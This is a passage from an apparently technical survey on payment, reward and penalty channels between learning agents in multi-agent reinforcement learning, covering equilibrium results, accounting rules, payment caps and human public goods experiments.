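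The theorem is that every equilibrium of a two-player payment game is a weak Pareto improvement on the outcome without payments, meaning that neither user is worse off. To prove this, suppose that user 2 earns less in some equilibrium than it would without payments. User 2 could then replace its own payments with a promise to return whatever user 1 pays in each outcome. The two sets of payments would cancel, so the agents would face the original game and user 2 would earn what it earns without payments. User 2 would therefore gain by changing its payments, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

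In Chicken, user 2 could cancel the promise of 20 by promising to pay 20 back in the same outcome. Whether this helps depends on where the two learners would settle in the original game, which has more than one equilibrium:

- If player 1 would swerve and player 2 would go straight, user 2's baseline is 2. Cancelling raises its payoff from 0 to 2, so player 1's promise cannot leave it at 0 in equilibrium.
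- If player 1 would go straight and player 2 would swerve, user 2's baseline is already 0. Cancelling gains it nothing, and the theorem allows an equilibrium that leaves it there.

If half of all training runs would settle each way, user 2's baseline averages 1, and user 2 would again do better to cancel. Geffner and colleagues count the promise as harmful because they compare its result with the equilibrium that is best for the group, whereas Kolumbus and colleagues compare it with what the particular learners would have earned on their own. Both results are correct, but the theorem does not protect a recipient whose learner would have settled on the worse equilibrium anyway.

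The theorem also assumes more about the recipient than most training setups provide. User 2 has to know user 1's payment policy and be able to promise payments just as large. An agent that cannot pay, like the ordinary learner that Yang and colleagues paired with a LIO agent, cannot cancel anything. The theorem does not describe how users would find an equilibrium, a question that Kolumbus and colleagues leave aside.

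The theorem also requires payment policies to stay fixed long enough for the agents to learn, so it does not cover a payer that stops paying once the recipient has formed a habit. Chelărescu's unpaid lever-puller falls outside the theorem for the further reason that it was not behaving like a no-regret learner, since it would have done better by always standing still.

The proof fails with three players, because a player may be unable to cancel payments between two others at an acceptable price. This happens to B when A promises to pay C for harming B. The seller loses in a similar way in Kolumbus and colleagues' auction results, where revenue falls because bidders pay each other to bid low.

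### What learning agents lose without penalties

Banning penalties would not reduce cooperation if one agent always gained enough from another's action to pay for it. In two-player Escape Room, for example, A gains 10 from an action that costs B only 1. But a ban can prevent cooperation when many agents each benefit a little. Suppose that one agent in a group of ten can clean the river at a cost of 1, and that each of the other nine gains 0.3 from it. Cleaning is worth 2.7 to them in total, but no single agent would pay more than 1 to gain 0.3. At least four would have to share the payment, and each would prefer that the others pay. If penalties were allowed, a single agent could threaten a fine of 1.1 for not cleaning, and would pay nothing once the cleaner obeyed.

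*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien) tested fines in groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents. Each agent learned separately by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. In every round, each agent chose whether to contribute to a public good and named an action to fine. The researchers then paired the agents at random, and an agent collected the fine if its partner had taken the named action. More than 90% of agents cooperated in groups of all three sizes, whereas cooperation was low and unstable without fines.

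In the groups of 64, averaged over 25 runs, about 50 agents ended up contributing and fining defectors. About 10 contributed but fined other contributors, and about 4 defected and fined contributors. In roughly 22% of rounds, therefore, a typical contributor met an agent that would fine it for contributing. These fines do not show up in the group's total reward, because each one only moves reward from one agent to another.

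This good result may also be fragile. Once nearly everyone contributes, an agent that fines defectors rarely collects anything, while one that fines contributors collects in almost every round. More agents should therefore switch to fining contributors if they keep exploring. Schmid and colleagues analysed the two-player prisoner's dilemma and found that the strategies cycle without a stable equilibrium. They suggest that learning still settled on cooperation because exploration declined almost to zero during the run.

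Schmid and colleagues also replaced the fine with a reward in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Learning became less stable, and cooperation either increased or nearly vanished, depending on the size of the reward. This is evidence against relying on rewards alone, but their agents used one fixed amount and, unlike LIO, did not account for how the recipient learns.

Dong and colleagues' larger experiments show more clearly when penalties might be useful. In Cleanup, each agent could reward another, penalise it or do nothing, and lost reward equal to a tenth of the size of any incentive it gave. Agents that left incentives to others did better than those that gave them, so incentives collapsed and cooperation rose and fell. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues added a training term that makes agents with similar behaviour in the environment give similar incentives. In a five-agent run, the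 apple gatherers at first rewarded cleaners and penalised agents that stood beside the waste without cleaning it. After about 3.9 million steps, three agents gathered apples, two cleaned, and the gatherers gave only rewards.

The agents therefore used penalties while learning to cooperate, but not once they were cooperating. Dong and colleagues did not train the same system with penalties disabled, so the run does not show whether the agents needed them. It does suggest that stopping agents from free-riding on each other's incentives matters more than the choice between rewards and penalties. Without the added term, the same agents could still fine each other, but they did worse than every rival method in five-agent Cleanup.

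### Rewards and penalties among people

Economists have long compared rewards and penalties in public goods games with human players. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything. In the version with punishment, players see what the others gave and can then pay to reduce the others' earnings.

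*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 7,100 people and 360 variants of the game. The variants differed in features such as group size, number of rounds and whether players could talk. In the first and broader phase, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes fully, because players together lost more from punishing and being punished than they gained from the extra contributions.

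The effect varied widely around that average. Punishment raised efficiency by 43% in the most favourable group of variants and lowered it by 44% in the least favourable. The best predictor was whether players could communicate, which made the effect of punishment more favourable. The amount of damage a punishment did relative to its price hardly mattered. If contributions rise in a test with fines, a designer therefore cannot conclude that the agents are better off. Nor can the designer expect to solve the problem by changing the price of fines.

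People also punish those who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and every token in the pot returned 0.4 to each member. A player could spend one token to take three from another. In some cities, including Boston, players punished almost only those who had contributed less than the punisher, but in others, such as Athens and Muscat, they often punished those who had contributed as much or more.

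With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90% in the most cooperative. Cities where players punished cooperators more had lower contributions. In those cities, punishment also did less to make low contributors give more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Revenge was one plausible cause, since players who had been punished in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next. These are correlations between cities, so other differences may contribute, but the results show that players who can penalise others do not reliably target defectors.

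*Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) provides the most direct evidence on removing penalties from a channel that also allows rewards. In the experiment, 192 people played in fixed groups of four for 50 rounds. After each round, some groups could only punish, some could only reward, some could do both, and control groups could do neither. Contributions declined in the control groups but stayed high in all the others. Groups that could do both did not contribute or earn significantly more than groups that could only reward. Among the groups that could do both, those that punished more earned less.

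Two features of this design favoured rewards. A reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver, so the reward groups could earn more money. As a share of the maximum they could have earned, they did no better than the punishment groups. Players also kept the same identity throughout, which let them return favours. Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007), in *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, used rewards that cost the giver exactly what the recipient gained. Rand and colleagues report that the experimenters in this earlier study shuffled identities between rounds, and that players gave fewer rewards as time went on. A budget-balanced channel between agents that cannot recognise each other is closer to this earlier study.

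Comparisons between reward and punishment can also be biased if one has a larger effect for the same spending. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models can join an institution in which a token spent on reward gives another player one token, while a token spent on punishment takes away three. Punishment could look more effective in such a setup merely because each token spent on it changes the other player's total by three times as much.

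Shared funding can keep rewards going when no individual wants to pay for them. In an experiment by the economist Gary Charness and co-authors, described by UC Santa Barbara, a 20% levy on every player's earnings financed the rewards, and cooperation rose without any punishment. In the river example, a similar levy could collect the cleaner's pay from all nine beneficiaries. However, someone must have the power to collect the levy, and it takes reward from agents that have not agreed to give it.

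Banning penalties may harm cooperation less among language models than among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models of several sizes in a four-player public goods game, with and without punishment. Punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human study used for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among the models. The models also punished higher contributors more. Revenge does not seem to explain this, since the punishment a model received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next.

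## Making the payer bear the cost

When incentives cost the payer nothing, it has no reason to consider whether what it buys is worth paying for. Charging the payer seems an obvious safeguard and does prevent some abuses, but how much it prevents depends on exactly what the payer gives up.

### Four ways to account for an incentive

A designer can choose among four accounting rules:

- The system creates the incentive from nothing, so the recipient gains and nobody loses.
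- The payer's learning algorithm counts a cost when it adjusts the incentive function, but the payer keeps its whole task reward. LIO works this way.
- The payer spends from a separate budget that it can only give away.
- The payer gives up part of its own reward and the recipient gains exactly that amount, which makes the payment a budget-balanced transfer.

Suppose ten agents share an orchard, and agent B can do three jobs. Each job costs B 1.5, and agent A can get B to do it by paying 2. Opening a gate gives A 5, and fetching a distant apple gives A 1. Cleaning the river gives 0.3 each to A and the eight others, or 2.7 in all. After subtracting B's cost, the group gains 3.5 from the gate and 1.2 from the cleaning, but loses 0.5 from the apple.

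| Accounting rule | Jobs A pays for | Change in the group's environmental reward |
|---|---|---|
| Created from nothing | Gate, apple, cleaning | +4.2 |
| Learning cost with weight 0.0001 | Gate, apple, cleaning | +4.2 |
| Learning cost with weight 1 | Gate | +3.5 |
| Separate budget of 6 | Gate, apple, cleaning | +4.2 |
| Separate budget of 4 | Gate, apple | +3.0 |
| Budget-balanced transfer | Gate | +3.5 |

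Free incentives do well here because A gains 0.3 from the cleaning and so will arrange it. If A has to pay the full price, it stops buying both the wasteful apple and the useful cleaning. Adjusting the weight on the learning cost doesn't solve this, because A pays for the apple at any weight below 0.5 but for the cleaning only at weights below 0.15. Every weight that allows the cleaning therefore also allows the wasteful apple. With a separate budget of 4, A picks the apple over the cleaning because it ranks jobs by its own gain.

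Yang and colleagues set LIO's cost weight to 0 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup, so incentives in the prisoner's dilemma were free. In that game, a LIO agent got an ordinary learner to cooperate while it defected itself. Charging the agent the full price of its incentives might not have prevented this. A payment of slightly more than 1 would still have bought the other player's cooperation and left the payer with nearly all the gain, as in Kolumbus and colleagues' example.

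Yang and colleagues kept the cost of giving out of the policy's reward because the policy doesn't determine what the agent gives. They accept that if giving is one of an agent's ordinary actions, the cost should be included in the policy's reward.

### Gifting experiments

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) makes gift-giving one of the agents' ordinary actions and compares three ways of funding it. In its environment, Harvest, ten agents gather apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch that the agents pick clean stays empty for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent can fire one beam that removes others from play for 25 steps, and another that splits a gift of 1 among the agents in range.

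Under the budget-balanced rule, each gift cost the giver 1. Under the fixed budget, each agent had 40 to give away per episode. Under the replenishable budget, an agent received 1 to give away for every two apples it gathered.

Without gifts, the agents became greedy and stripped the orchard from about episode 1,500 of training to about episode 3,500. They recovered by learning to shoot each other, which reduced the number of gatherers. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse. The budget-balanced agents' performance dipped only briefly and peaked around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the rest. But all the groups ended with about the same return, and those that could give gifts had almost stopped doing so.

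Lupu and Precup's main explanation starts with early training, when agents often gave gifts at random. Under the budget-balanced rule, each such gift reduced the giver's reward if anyone was in range. Agents may therefore have learned to shoot their neighbours to avoid losing reward, and may already have been skilled with the beam when overcrowding became a problem. In tests with both beams disabled, the budget-balanced agents also gathered more sustainably than the others between episodes 1,500 and 3,000, which suggests some restraint, but they too became greedy later. The curves average only four hyperparameter settings in one environment, so they are weak support for a general rule that gifts should reduce the giver's reward.

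*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studied budget-balanced gifts in Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. Each player gets 2 if both hunt, and a player that forages always gets 1. A player that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. Each player can also give the other 10. The table shows how often joint hunting emerged in 1,024 runs.

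| Payoff for hunting alone | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting was risky, but most runs still ended in foraging. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents able to give gifts did slightly worse in the safest version because the extra actions made exploration harder.

They also prove that, in a game played once, budget-balanced gifts add no new pure equilibria, which are Nash equilibria in which no player chooses at random. If agent $i$ gives $g_i$, shared equally among the other $N-1$ players, gifts change its payoff by

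$$-g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j .$$

Agent $i$ gains $g_i$ by giving nothing, whatever the others do. So no agent gives in equilibrium, and the game's pure equilibria are the same as before.

The proof rules out new equilibria in which gifts leave someone exploited, but only when each agent chooses its gift without seeing what the recipient does. Offers and threats depend on what the recipient does, so the proof does not cover them. The same reasoning would apply to a costly fine, because an agent that must set its fine in advance always does better by saving the cost. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated games can have new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on receiving a gift. Even in a single round, the conditional promise of 20 in Chicken removed the equilibrium that was best for the group.

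The proof also does not show which of the existing equilibria the agents will reach. Wang and colleagues also tested Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which the two players prefer different equilibria. They counted either equilibrium as a success, and every run succeeded, with or without gifts. The test therefore does not show whether a player could use gifts to steer the other towards the equilibrium it prefers.

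### Recent transfer schemes

In the scheme that Altmann and colleagues proposed in 2026, transfers sum to zero between two agents but not always among three. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the sender's reward. The lowest reply is added to the sender's reward, and each neighbour's reply is subtracted from that neighbour's own reward. Suppose A earns 3, B earns 0 and C earns 1, these are also their average rewards, and only A reports its reward, to both B and C. B replies −3 and C replies −2, so A loses 3 while B gains 3 and C gains 2, which is 2 more in total than A loses.

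*Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses transfers that do balance. In its prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. A defector would pay up to 0.8 for the other's cooperation but needs to pay only 0.2. The defector then ends with 0.8 and the cooperator with the same 0.2 as under mutual defection, so the payer again takes the whole gain. Their total of 1 is also less than the 1.2 they would get from mutual cooperation.

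Liu and colleagues prove that balanced transfers can sustain the outcome with the highest total payoff in games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions. They assume something like escrow, where a player collects only if it keeps to the agreed strategy. In this equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its payments or only its action, but it might gain by changing both at once. As in LIO, each player learns by adjusting its actions to increase its payoff plus the payments it receives, without subtracting what it pays.

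In *History Matters*, Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) keep money separate from reward altogether. They trained two agents by Q-learning for 5,000 episodes of 20 steps. The agents took turns being able to help each other. Helping reduced the helper's reward by 1 and increased the other agent's by 100. Without money, both learned never to help and received no reward.

With money, each agent began with a balance of one unit. Before each turn, the agent that would benefit could pay one unit if it had the money, and a contract then required the other to help. Both agents learned to pay every time. Each helped on all ten of its turns and earned 990, which is ten benefits of 100 minus ten costs of 1. They could make all these trades by passing a single unit back and forth.

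This is a large cooperation gain from a very small budget, but the experiment does not test whether the helper would choose to accept the payment. The contract binds the helper as soon as the other agent pays, at a price Lu and colleagues fixed in advance. Money also has no value after the last step, so a payer would spend its unit on any help worth more than nothing to it, even if the helper lost 100 by providing it.

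### What a charge prevents

A payer that bears the full cost of its payments, including bribes, will not pay more for an action than it gains from that action. But it does not count any loss to third parties when deciding whether to pay.

*Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) gives an example in which all the losses count. Five agents choose between a default plan and a new one, and each can veto the new plan.

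| Agent | Value of default plan | Value of new plan | Payment received under new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | −4 |

Agent 5 gains 8 from the new plan and pays 4 to compensate the agents that would lose. No agent then has a reason to veto it, and the total value rises from 13 to 17.

If the new plan were worth only 5 to agent 5, the total would fall to 11. Agent 5's gain of 2 would not cover the 4 it needs to pay, so the charge would prevent a wasteful purchase. If three votes were enough, however, agent 5 could win over agent 2, which is indifferent, and either agent 3 or agent 4, which would each lose 1. It could then pay slightly more than 1 to pass a plan that lowers the group's total by 2. Kavner shows that such an outcome is not stable if all five can renegotiate together, but the losers would have to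 organise and pay for a better one.

Giving the payer a separate budget is weaker protection than making it bear the cost. Kavner notes that older models of election bribery often give the briber a fixed budget. Such a budget caps what the briber can spend but gives it no reason to spend less.

### Why threats stay cheap

A charge does much less to stop a threat than an offer, because the payer bears the cost only when the threat fails. In Escape Room with a trained recipient, agent A pays a promised reward in about 93% of choices but imposes a fine in only 7%. It therefore stops offering a reward for pulling the lever once each reward costs it more than about 10, but keeps threatening a fine until each fine costs it about 140. A designer who raised both costs equally would eliminate offers long before threats.

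The cost matters more early on, while refusals are common. In the model of *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, the sender's cost alone determines how far punishers fall behind players that leave punishment to others. A learner that has to fine another agent 100 times, at a cost of 2 per fine, spends 200 before the other agent obeys. In Escape Room, it would recover that in about 22 successful rounds.

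A charge also helps if the payer, A, is not committed to its threat. Once B has refused, fining B reduces A's own reward and cannot change what B did, so A would prefer not to impose the fine if it decides afresh. The charge protects B less when A uses a learned incentive function, because the function applies the fine automatically after a refusal and may change too slowly for B to benefit from waiting.

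One remedy is to charge A for the fine it would impose, whether or not B refuses. The designer can find this amount by querying the incentive function for the case where B refuses. A would then lose 2 in every round in which it threatens a fine of 2. A similar charge on unpaid promises would make the promise of 20 in Chicken unprofitable. The remedy would also eliminate some useful threats. For example, an agent that gains 0.3 from a clean river would no longer threaten a fine of 1.1 to get it cleaned.

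None of this stops extortion in which the threat is an ordinary action. If A threatens to destroy B's apples unless B transfers 2, B is the payer, so a budget-balanced rule charges the victim.

### Rich and poor payers

When agents must pay to influence others, those with more to spend have more influence. Lupu and Precup note that a replenishable budget can make agents more influential as they become richer. Charging agents for threats also favours richer ones. If training a reluctant recipient costs 200, an agent with 500 to spend can afford it but an agent with 50 cannot.

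The gap matters less if each agent has something the other wants. Suppose that in Lu and colleagues' game, A starts with one unit and B with none, and both still pay whenever they can. B cannot buy help on the first turn, but A then pays B for help, and the unit passes back and forth as before. A ends with 991 and B with 890. If B had no help to sell, it could never earn the money to buy any.

Lack of money also weakens an agent's defences. If agents must hold enough to cover their promises, a rich agent can still make a harmful promise, but a poor one cannot cancel it by promising the same amount back.

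Letting agents go into debt would remove the bias, but it would also remove much of the restraint on their spending. Early in training, Lupu and Precup's budget-balanced agents gave away more than they gathered, so their running totals were negative. Equal fixed budgets avoid both problems but encourage waste, because agents gain nothing by keeping money they don't spend.

### Payers that stop paying

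A payer that bears the cost of incentives has a reason to stop paying once the recipient has learned the habit. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) shows how a payer can exploit that habit. The recipient in the paper's example favours whichever action would have earned it the most in total so far. It can do nothing, make a half effort that costs it 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or make a full effort that costs it 1/2 and always succeeds. Each success is worth 1 to the payer.

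If the payment never changes, the payer can earn at most 1/3 per round. It earns more by paying slightly more than 2/3 per success for the first half of the game and nothing afterwards. During the first half, the recipient makes a full effort and gains about 1/6 per round, which is about what a half effort would have earned it.

When the payments to the learner stop, its running total for full effort falls by 1/2 per round and its total for half effort by 1/6. It therefore switches to half effort, which still looks better than doing nothing because of the earlier payments. The half-effort total reaches zero only at the end of the game, so the learner works unpaid for the whole second half. The payer averages 5/12 per round and the learner about 0.

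The recipient would also have earned 0 without payments, so comparing total returns shows no exploitation. A designer has to look at the second half separately to see that the recipient loses 1/6 in every round.

The recipient also satisfies the usual no-regret condition, since no single action, repeated throughout the game, would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by doing nothing each time it made a half effort. A no-swap-regret learner corrects this kind of mistake, so the average amount it could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another shrinks to zero in the long run. Guruganesh and colleagues note that changing the payments over time gives the payer no advantage over the best fixed contract against such a learner. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) proves a related limit for a finite number of rounds, where the payer's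 extra gain is at most proportional to the recipient's swap regret per round.

A designer can also hide the game's length from the payer. If the game in the example continued, the recipient would soon stop working. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the payer's guaranteed advantage over a fixed contract shrinks as the range of possible lengths grows.

Preventing such pay cuts can leave both parties worse off. In some of the contract problems that Guruganesh and colleagues analyse, the payer and the recipient both earn more when the payer starts by paying generously and then stops than they would under the payer's best fixed contract.

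## Limiting the size of payments

Charging a payer for its incentives discourages waste, but it doesn't limit how much the payer can promise. Unlimited promises can prevent cooperation even among players who know every payoff and always pay what they owe.

### Why unlimited promises fail

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) uses a game in which two players can each contribute one unit to a public good. Contributing costs 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3 to each. Before playing, both players announce binding promises to pay each other, and these payments can depend on what either player does. Each cell in the table gives player 1's payoff first.

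| Who contributes | No promises | Each pays 2 for the other's unit | Player 1 changes its promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only player 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only player 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, each player does better by not contributing, so both get 0. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing their unit, contributing is never worse than not contributing, and both can end with 2.

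However, player 1 can do better by replacing its promise with an offer of 1.1 for every unit that either player contributes. It would then have to pay player 2 1.1 when it contributes its own unit, which offsets part of the 2 that player 2 would pay for that unit, so player 1 does better by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by not contributing, so it contributes alone. Player 1 ends with 2.9, and their total payoff falls from 4 to 3. As with the promise in Chicken, player 1 gains by making one of its own actions unattractive to itself.

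Earlier economists had found that promises to match contributions lead to efficient contributions, but Jackson and Wilkie point out that those models let players pay only in limited ways, such as in proportion to what others contribute. Yang and colleagues built a similar restriction into LIO, whose incentive function takes the other agents' actions as input but not the payer's own.

Jackson and Wilkie explain the failure with what they call a solo payoff. This is the most a player could secure if it alone could make promises, assuming the players then reach whichever equilibrium is worst for it. Each player's solo payoff in this game is 3. For example, player 1 could hold back its own unit and pay player 2 slightly more than 1 to contribute, which would leave player 1 with almost 3 of the 4 it gains.

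With two players, a fixed pair of promises can produce an outcome in equilibrium only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. As in Kolumbus and colleagues' proof, either player can cancel the other's promises and then add whatever promise suits it best. Each player can therefore insist on 3, but together they can earn at most 4, so the only equilibria have the players choosing their promises at random, and all of these equilibria are inefficient.

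A small change in the payoffs can remove the problem. Suppose both players get 3 if both contribute and 1 if neither does, while a lone contributor gets 0 and the other player gets 4. The solo payoffs are still 3, and joint contribution now gives each player 3 as well. Each player can support joint contribution by promising to pay the other 1 if it holds back while the other contributes.

Promises are harder to cancel with three or more players. Suppose player 1 promises to pay a large sum $M$ to each of two others if player 1 takes a certain action. To cancel this, player 2 would have to pay back $2M$ although it would receive only $M$. The promise therefore acts as a bond that player 1 forfeits by taking the action. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, with three or more players, every equilibrium of the original game can still be sustained when promises are allowed, as can any outcome that leaves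 each player at least as well off as in one of those equilibria.

This makes cooperation possible in many more games, but bad equilibria remain. If all the players except one can coordinate their promises, they can also cancel that player's bond together. The proof uses bonds more than twice as large as the biggest difference between any player's payoffs, so a low cap on payments could prevent groups from cooperating this way.

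### The range of useful payments

Suppose an action has an opportunity cost of $y$ for the recipient and benefits the payer by $x$. Neither loses from a payment $z$ if

$$y \le z \le x.$$

In Escape Room, agent B gives up 1 by pulling the lever and agent A gains 10, so a payment between 1 and 10 leaves both better off. A cap below 1 prevents cooperation, because no permitted payment compensates B. A cap above 10 changes nothing, because A has no reason to pay more than it gains. A cap between 1 and 10 allows cooperation but limits B's share of the benefit. Under LIO's cap of 2, B can gain at most 1 of the joint return of 9.

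When several agents benefit, the range has to account for their combined payments. In the earlier river example, where cleaning costs one agent 1 and gives nine others 0.3 each, a cap of 0.3 on each payer would let them pay the cleaner up to 2.7 together. A cap of 0.1 would limit them to 0.9 and end the cleaning.

A cap works best against harmful promises that are larger than any useful payment. The promise in Chicken had to exceed 11, so a cap of 11 would stop it. But in the public-goods game, the harmful promise can be smaller than the useful one. Each player gains 2 by holding back while the other contributes, so joint contribution is impossible under any cap below 2. Under a cap of 2, however, player 1 can promise 1.1 if one player contributes and 1.5 if both do. Player 1 then still does better by holding back and again ends with 2.9. Every cap that allows joint contribution therefore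 also allows player 1 to exploit player 2.

If the channel allows fines, a cap also limits how much harm a threat can do, because an agent facing one payer can refuse and lose no more than the largest fine. A cap below the opportunity cost doesn't eliminate threats, though, because a payer can combine a fine with a small reward. Suppose fines in Escape Room can't exceed 0.5. A could pay B 0.6 for pulling the lever and fine it 0.5 for refusing. B would get −0.4 by pulling and −0.5 by refusing, so it would pull and end 0.4 below its baseline of 0.

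### Small promises made in stages

Geffner and colleagues allow large promises but make players build them up gradually. In each round of their protocol, every player announces binding promises for the possible outcomes of the game. A player can promise to pay others or to destroy some of its own reward, but each round it can increase the amount it gives up in any one outcome by no more than a fixed cap. The players then vote on whether to continue. If any player votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far in force.

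In one example, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and both get −2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Player 2 does better with A whatever player 1 does, so without promises both choose A and forgo a combined return of 7.

A single round of unlimited promises could leave player 2 worse off than having no promises. If player 1 chooses B, player 2 gets −2 by choosing A and −3 by choosing B, so a payment of 1 makes the two choices equally good. Player 2 would then end at −2, although it would have had 0 without promises. The smallest useful payment is therefore 1 if player 2 compares B with choosing A after player 1 has chosen B, but 3 if it compares B with the original equilibrium.

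With a cap of 1 per round, player 1 can promise player 2 another 1 for the outcome where both choose B, and repeat this for six rounds. Their payoffs from that outcome change as follows:

$$(10,-3) \to (9,-2) \to (8,-1) \to (7,0) \to (6,1) \to (5,2) \to (4,3).$$

They then stop and both choose B. If either player departs from the plan earlier, they end the rounds and both choose A. Player 1 therefore can't profit by stopping at (9, −2), because it would get 0 instead of the 4 it would get by continuing. Each player would also get 0 without promises, so ending the rounds is a refusal rather than a threat.

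The cap keeps this response available. A player that switches from A to B alone gets −2, and one round of promises worth at most 1 can't make that switch attractive, so both choosing A remains an equilibrium after any single departure from the plan. A larger cap might let a player destroy that equilibrium before the other could stop it. Similarly, the harmful promise in Chicken would take twelve rounds at a cap of 1, and player 2 could end the process after the first.

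Geffner and colleagues prove their result for any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium, which roughly means one that survives small changes in payoffs. For any division of the highest possible total that leaves every player better off than in that equilibrium, the staged protocol has an equilibrium that produces it under some sufficiently small cap. If players can destroy their own reward but not pay each other, they can still reach any outcome of the original game that is better for all of them than that equilibrium.

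The result can fail when players are exactly indifferent between two actions. In one such game, both players get 5 in equilibrium, but either could switch to another action and still get 5. Player 1 promises to destroy a tiny amount of its own reward if they stay in this equilibrium, and to pay player 2 the same amount if player 2 alone switches. These promises can break the equilibrium in one round, however low the cap is. Player 1 then gets at least 9 and player 2 gets 2.

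The theorem also assumes that the players know all the payoffs, and the proof gives no practical figure for the cap. The protocol needs more rounds if the cap is smaller, if there are more players or actions, or if the payoffs are larger. Even with the right cap, the theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists but not that players will find it. A designer could imitate the protocol by limiting how far an incentive function can change between stages of training and letting any agent freeze the function. But the theorem would not cover agents that are still learning what their actions are worth.

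### Fixed caps, total budgets and relative caps

A designer can limit each payment, an agent's total spending, or the size of a payment relative to something else. The table applies several such limits to Escape Room. It assumes that each fine costs the payer as much as it takes from the recipient, and that B, once trained, still refuses by accident about 7% of the time.

| Limit on incentives | Can A pay B 2 for pulling the lever? | Can A fine B 2 for refusing? |
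|---|---|---|
| 0.5 each time | No | No |
| 2 each time | Yes | Yes |
| 100 in total | Yes, for about 54 rounds | Yes, for about 750 rounds |
| The recipient's own reward | No, because pulling earns B −1 | No, because standing still earns B 0 |
| Twice the recipient's opportunity cost | Yes | Yes |

The total budget, like a charge on the payer, restricts offers far more than threats. It also ends useful payments after a fixed number of rounds, even if both agents still gain from them.

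*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) identifies a further weakness in total budgets. In the paper, a mediator pays no-regret learners to move from one equilibrium to a better one. With any fixed total budget, the mediator fails if the game lasts long enough, because learners that ignore payments worth 100 in total, for example, lose at most 100, which becomes negligible when averaged over enough rounds.

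A fixed cap on payments per round is enough if each player makes one choice per round. The mediator pays a small bonus for the desired action and promises to compensate a player if others depart from the plan. These departures become rare, so the average payment can shrink towards zero. But if each round involves several moves and the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make, a fixed cap can fail, and the cap then has to increase with the length of the game.

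In these results, a mediator moves players towards an equilibrium that already exists. In Escape Room, B would rather stand still than pull the lever unpaid, so payments can't fall to zero without ending cooperation. A total budget therefore suits Escape Room even less than it suits the games that Zhang and colleagues analyse.

A designer might instead limit payments to a share of the recipient's own reward, so that an agent's income from others never exceeds what it earns from its task. But this would prevent A from paying B at all, since B earns −1 by pulling the lever. The same problem arises in Clean Up, a seven-agent version of the river game used in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). In a recorded run where the agents had learned to share rewards, one agent cleaned full-time and harvested no apples. This limit would have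 blocked every payment to that agent, although the others depended on its work.

Basing the limit on what the recipient earned before the channel existed, instead of on its current reward, wouldn't help B, which earned 0 then. Limiting payments to a multiple of the opportunity cost works better because that limit is tied to the lower end of the useful range. Limiting payments to a share of the payer's reward would also allow the offer in Escape Room, but it would give richer agents more influence, as unequal budgets do.

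Limiting fines to the recipient's own reward makes more sense. Nobody could then fine an agent that had earned nothing, so B could safely stand still. Agents could still fine a neighbour that gathered many apples without cleaning. If payments were also capped at twice the opportunity cost, A could make its offer in Escape Room but not its threat. However, agents could still threaten to take everything another agent had earned.

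### How much reward agents need to share

Willis and colleagues measure how much reward agents must exchange before selfish learning leads to cooperation. Each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s original reward, its new reward is

$$R'_i = sR_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j .$$

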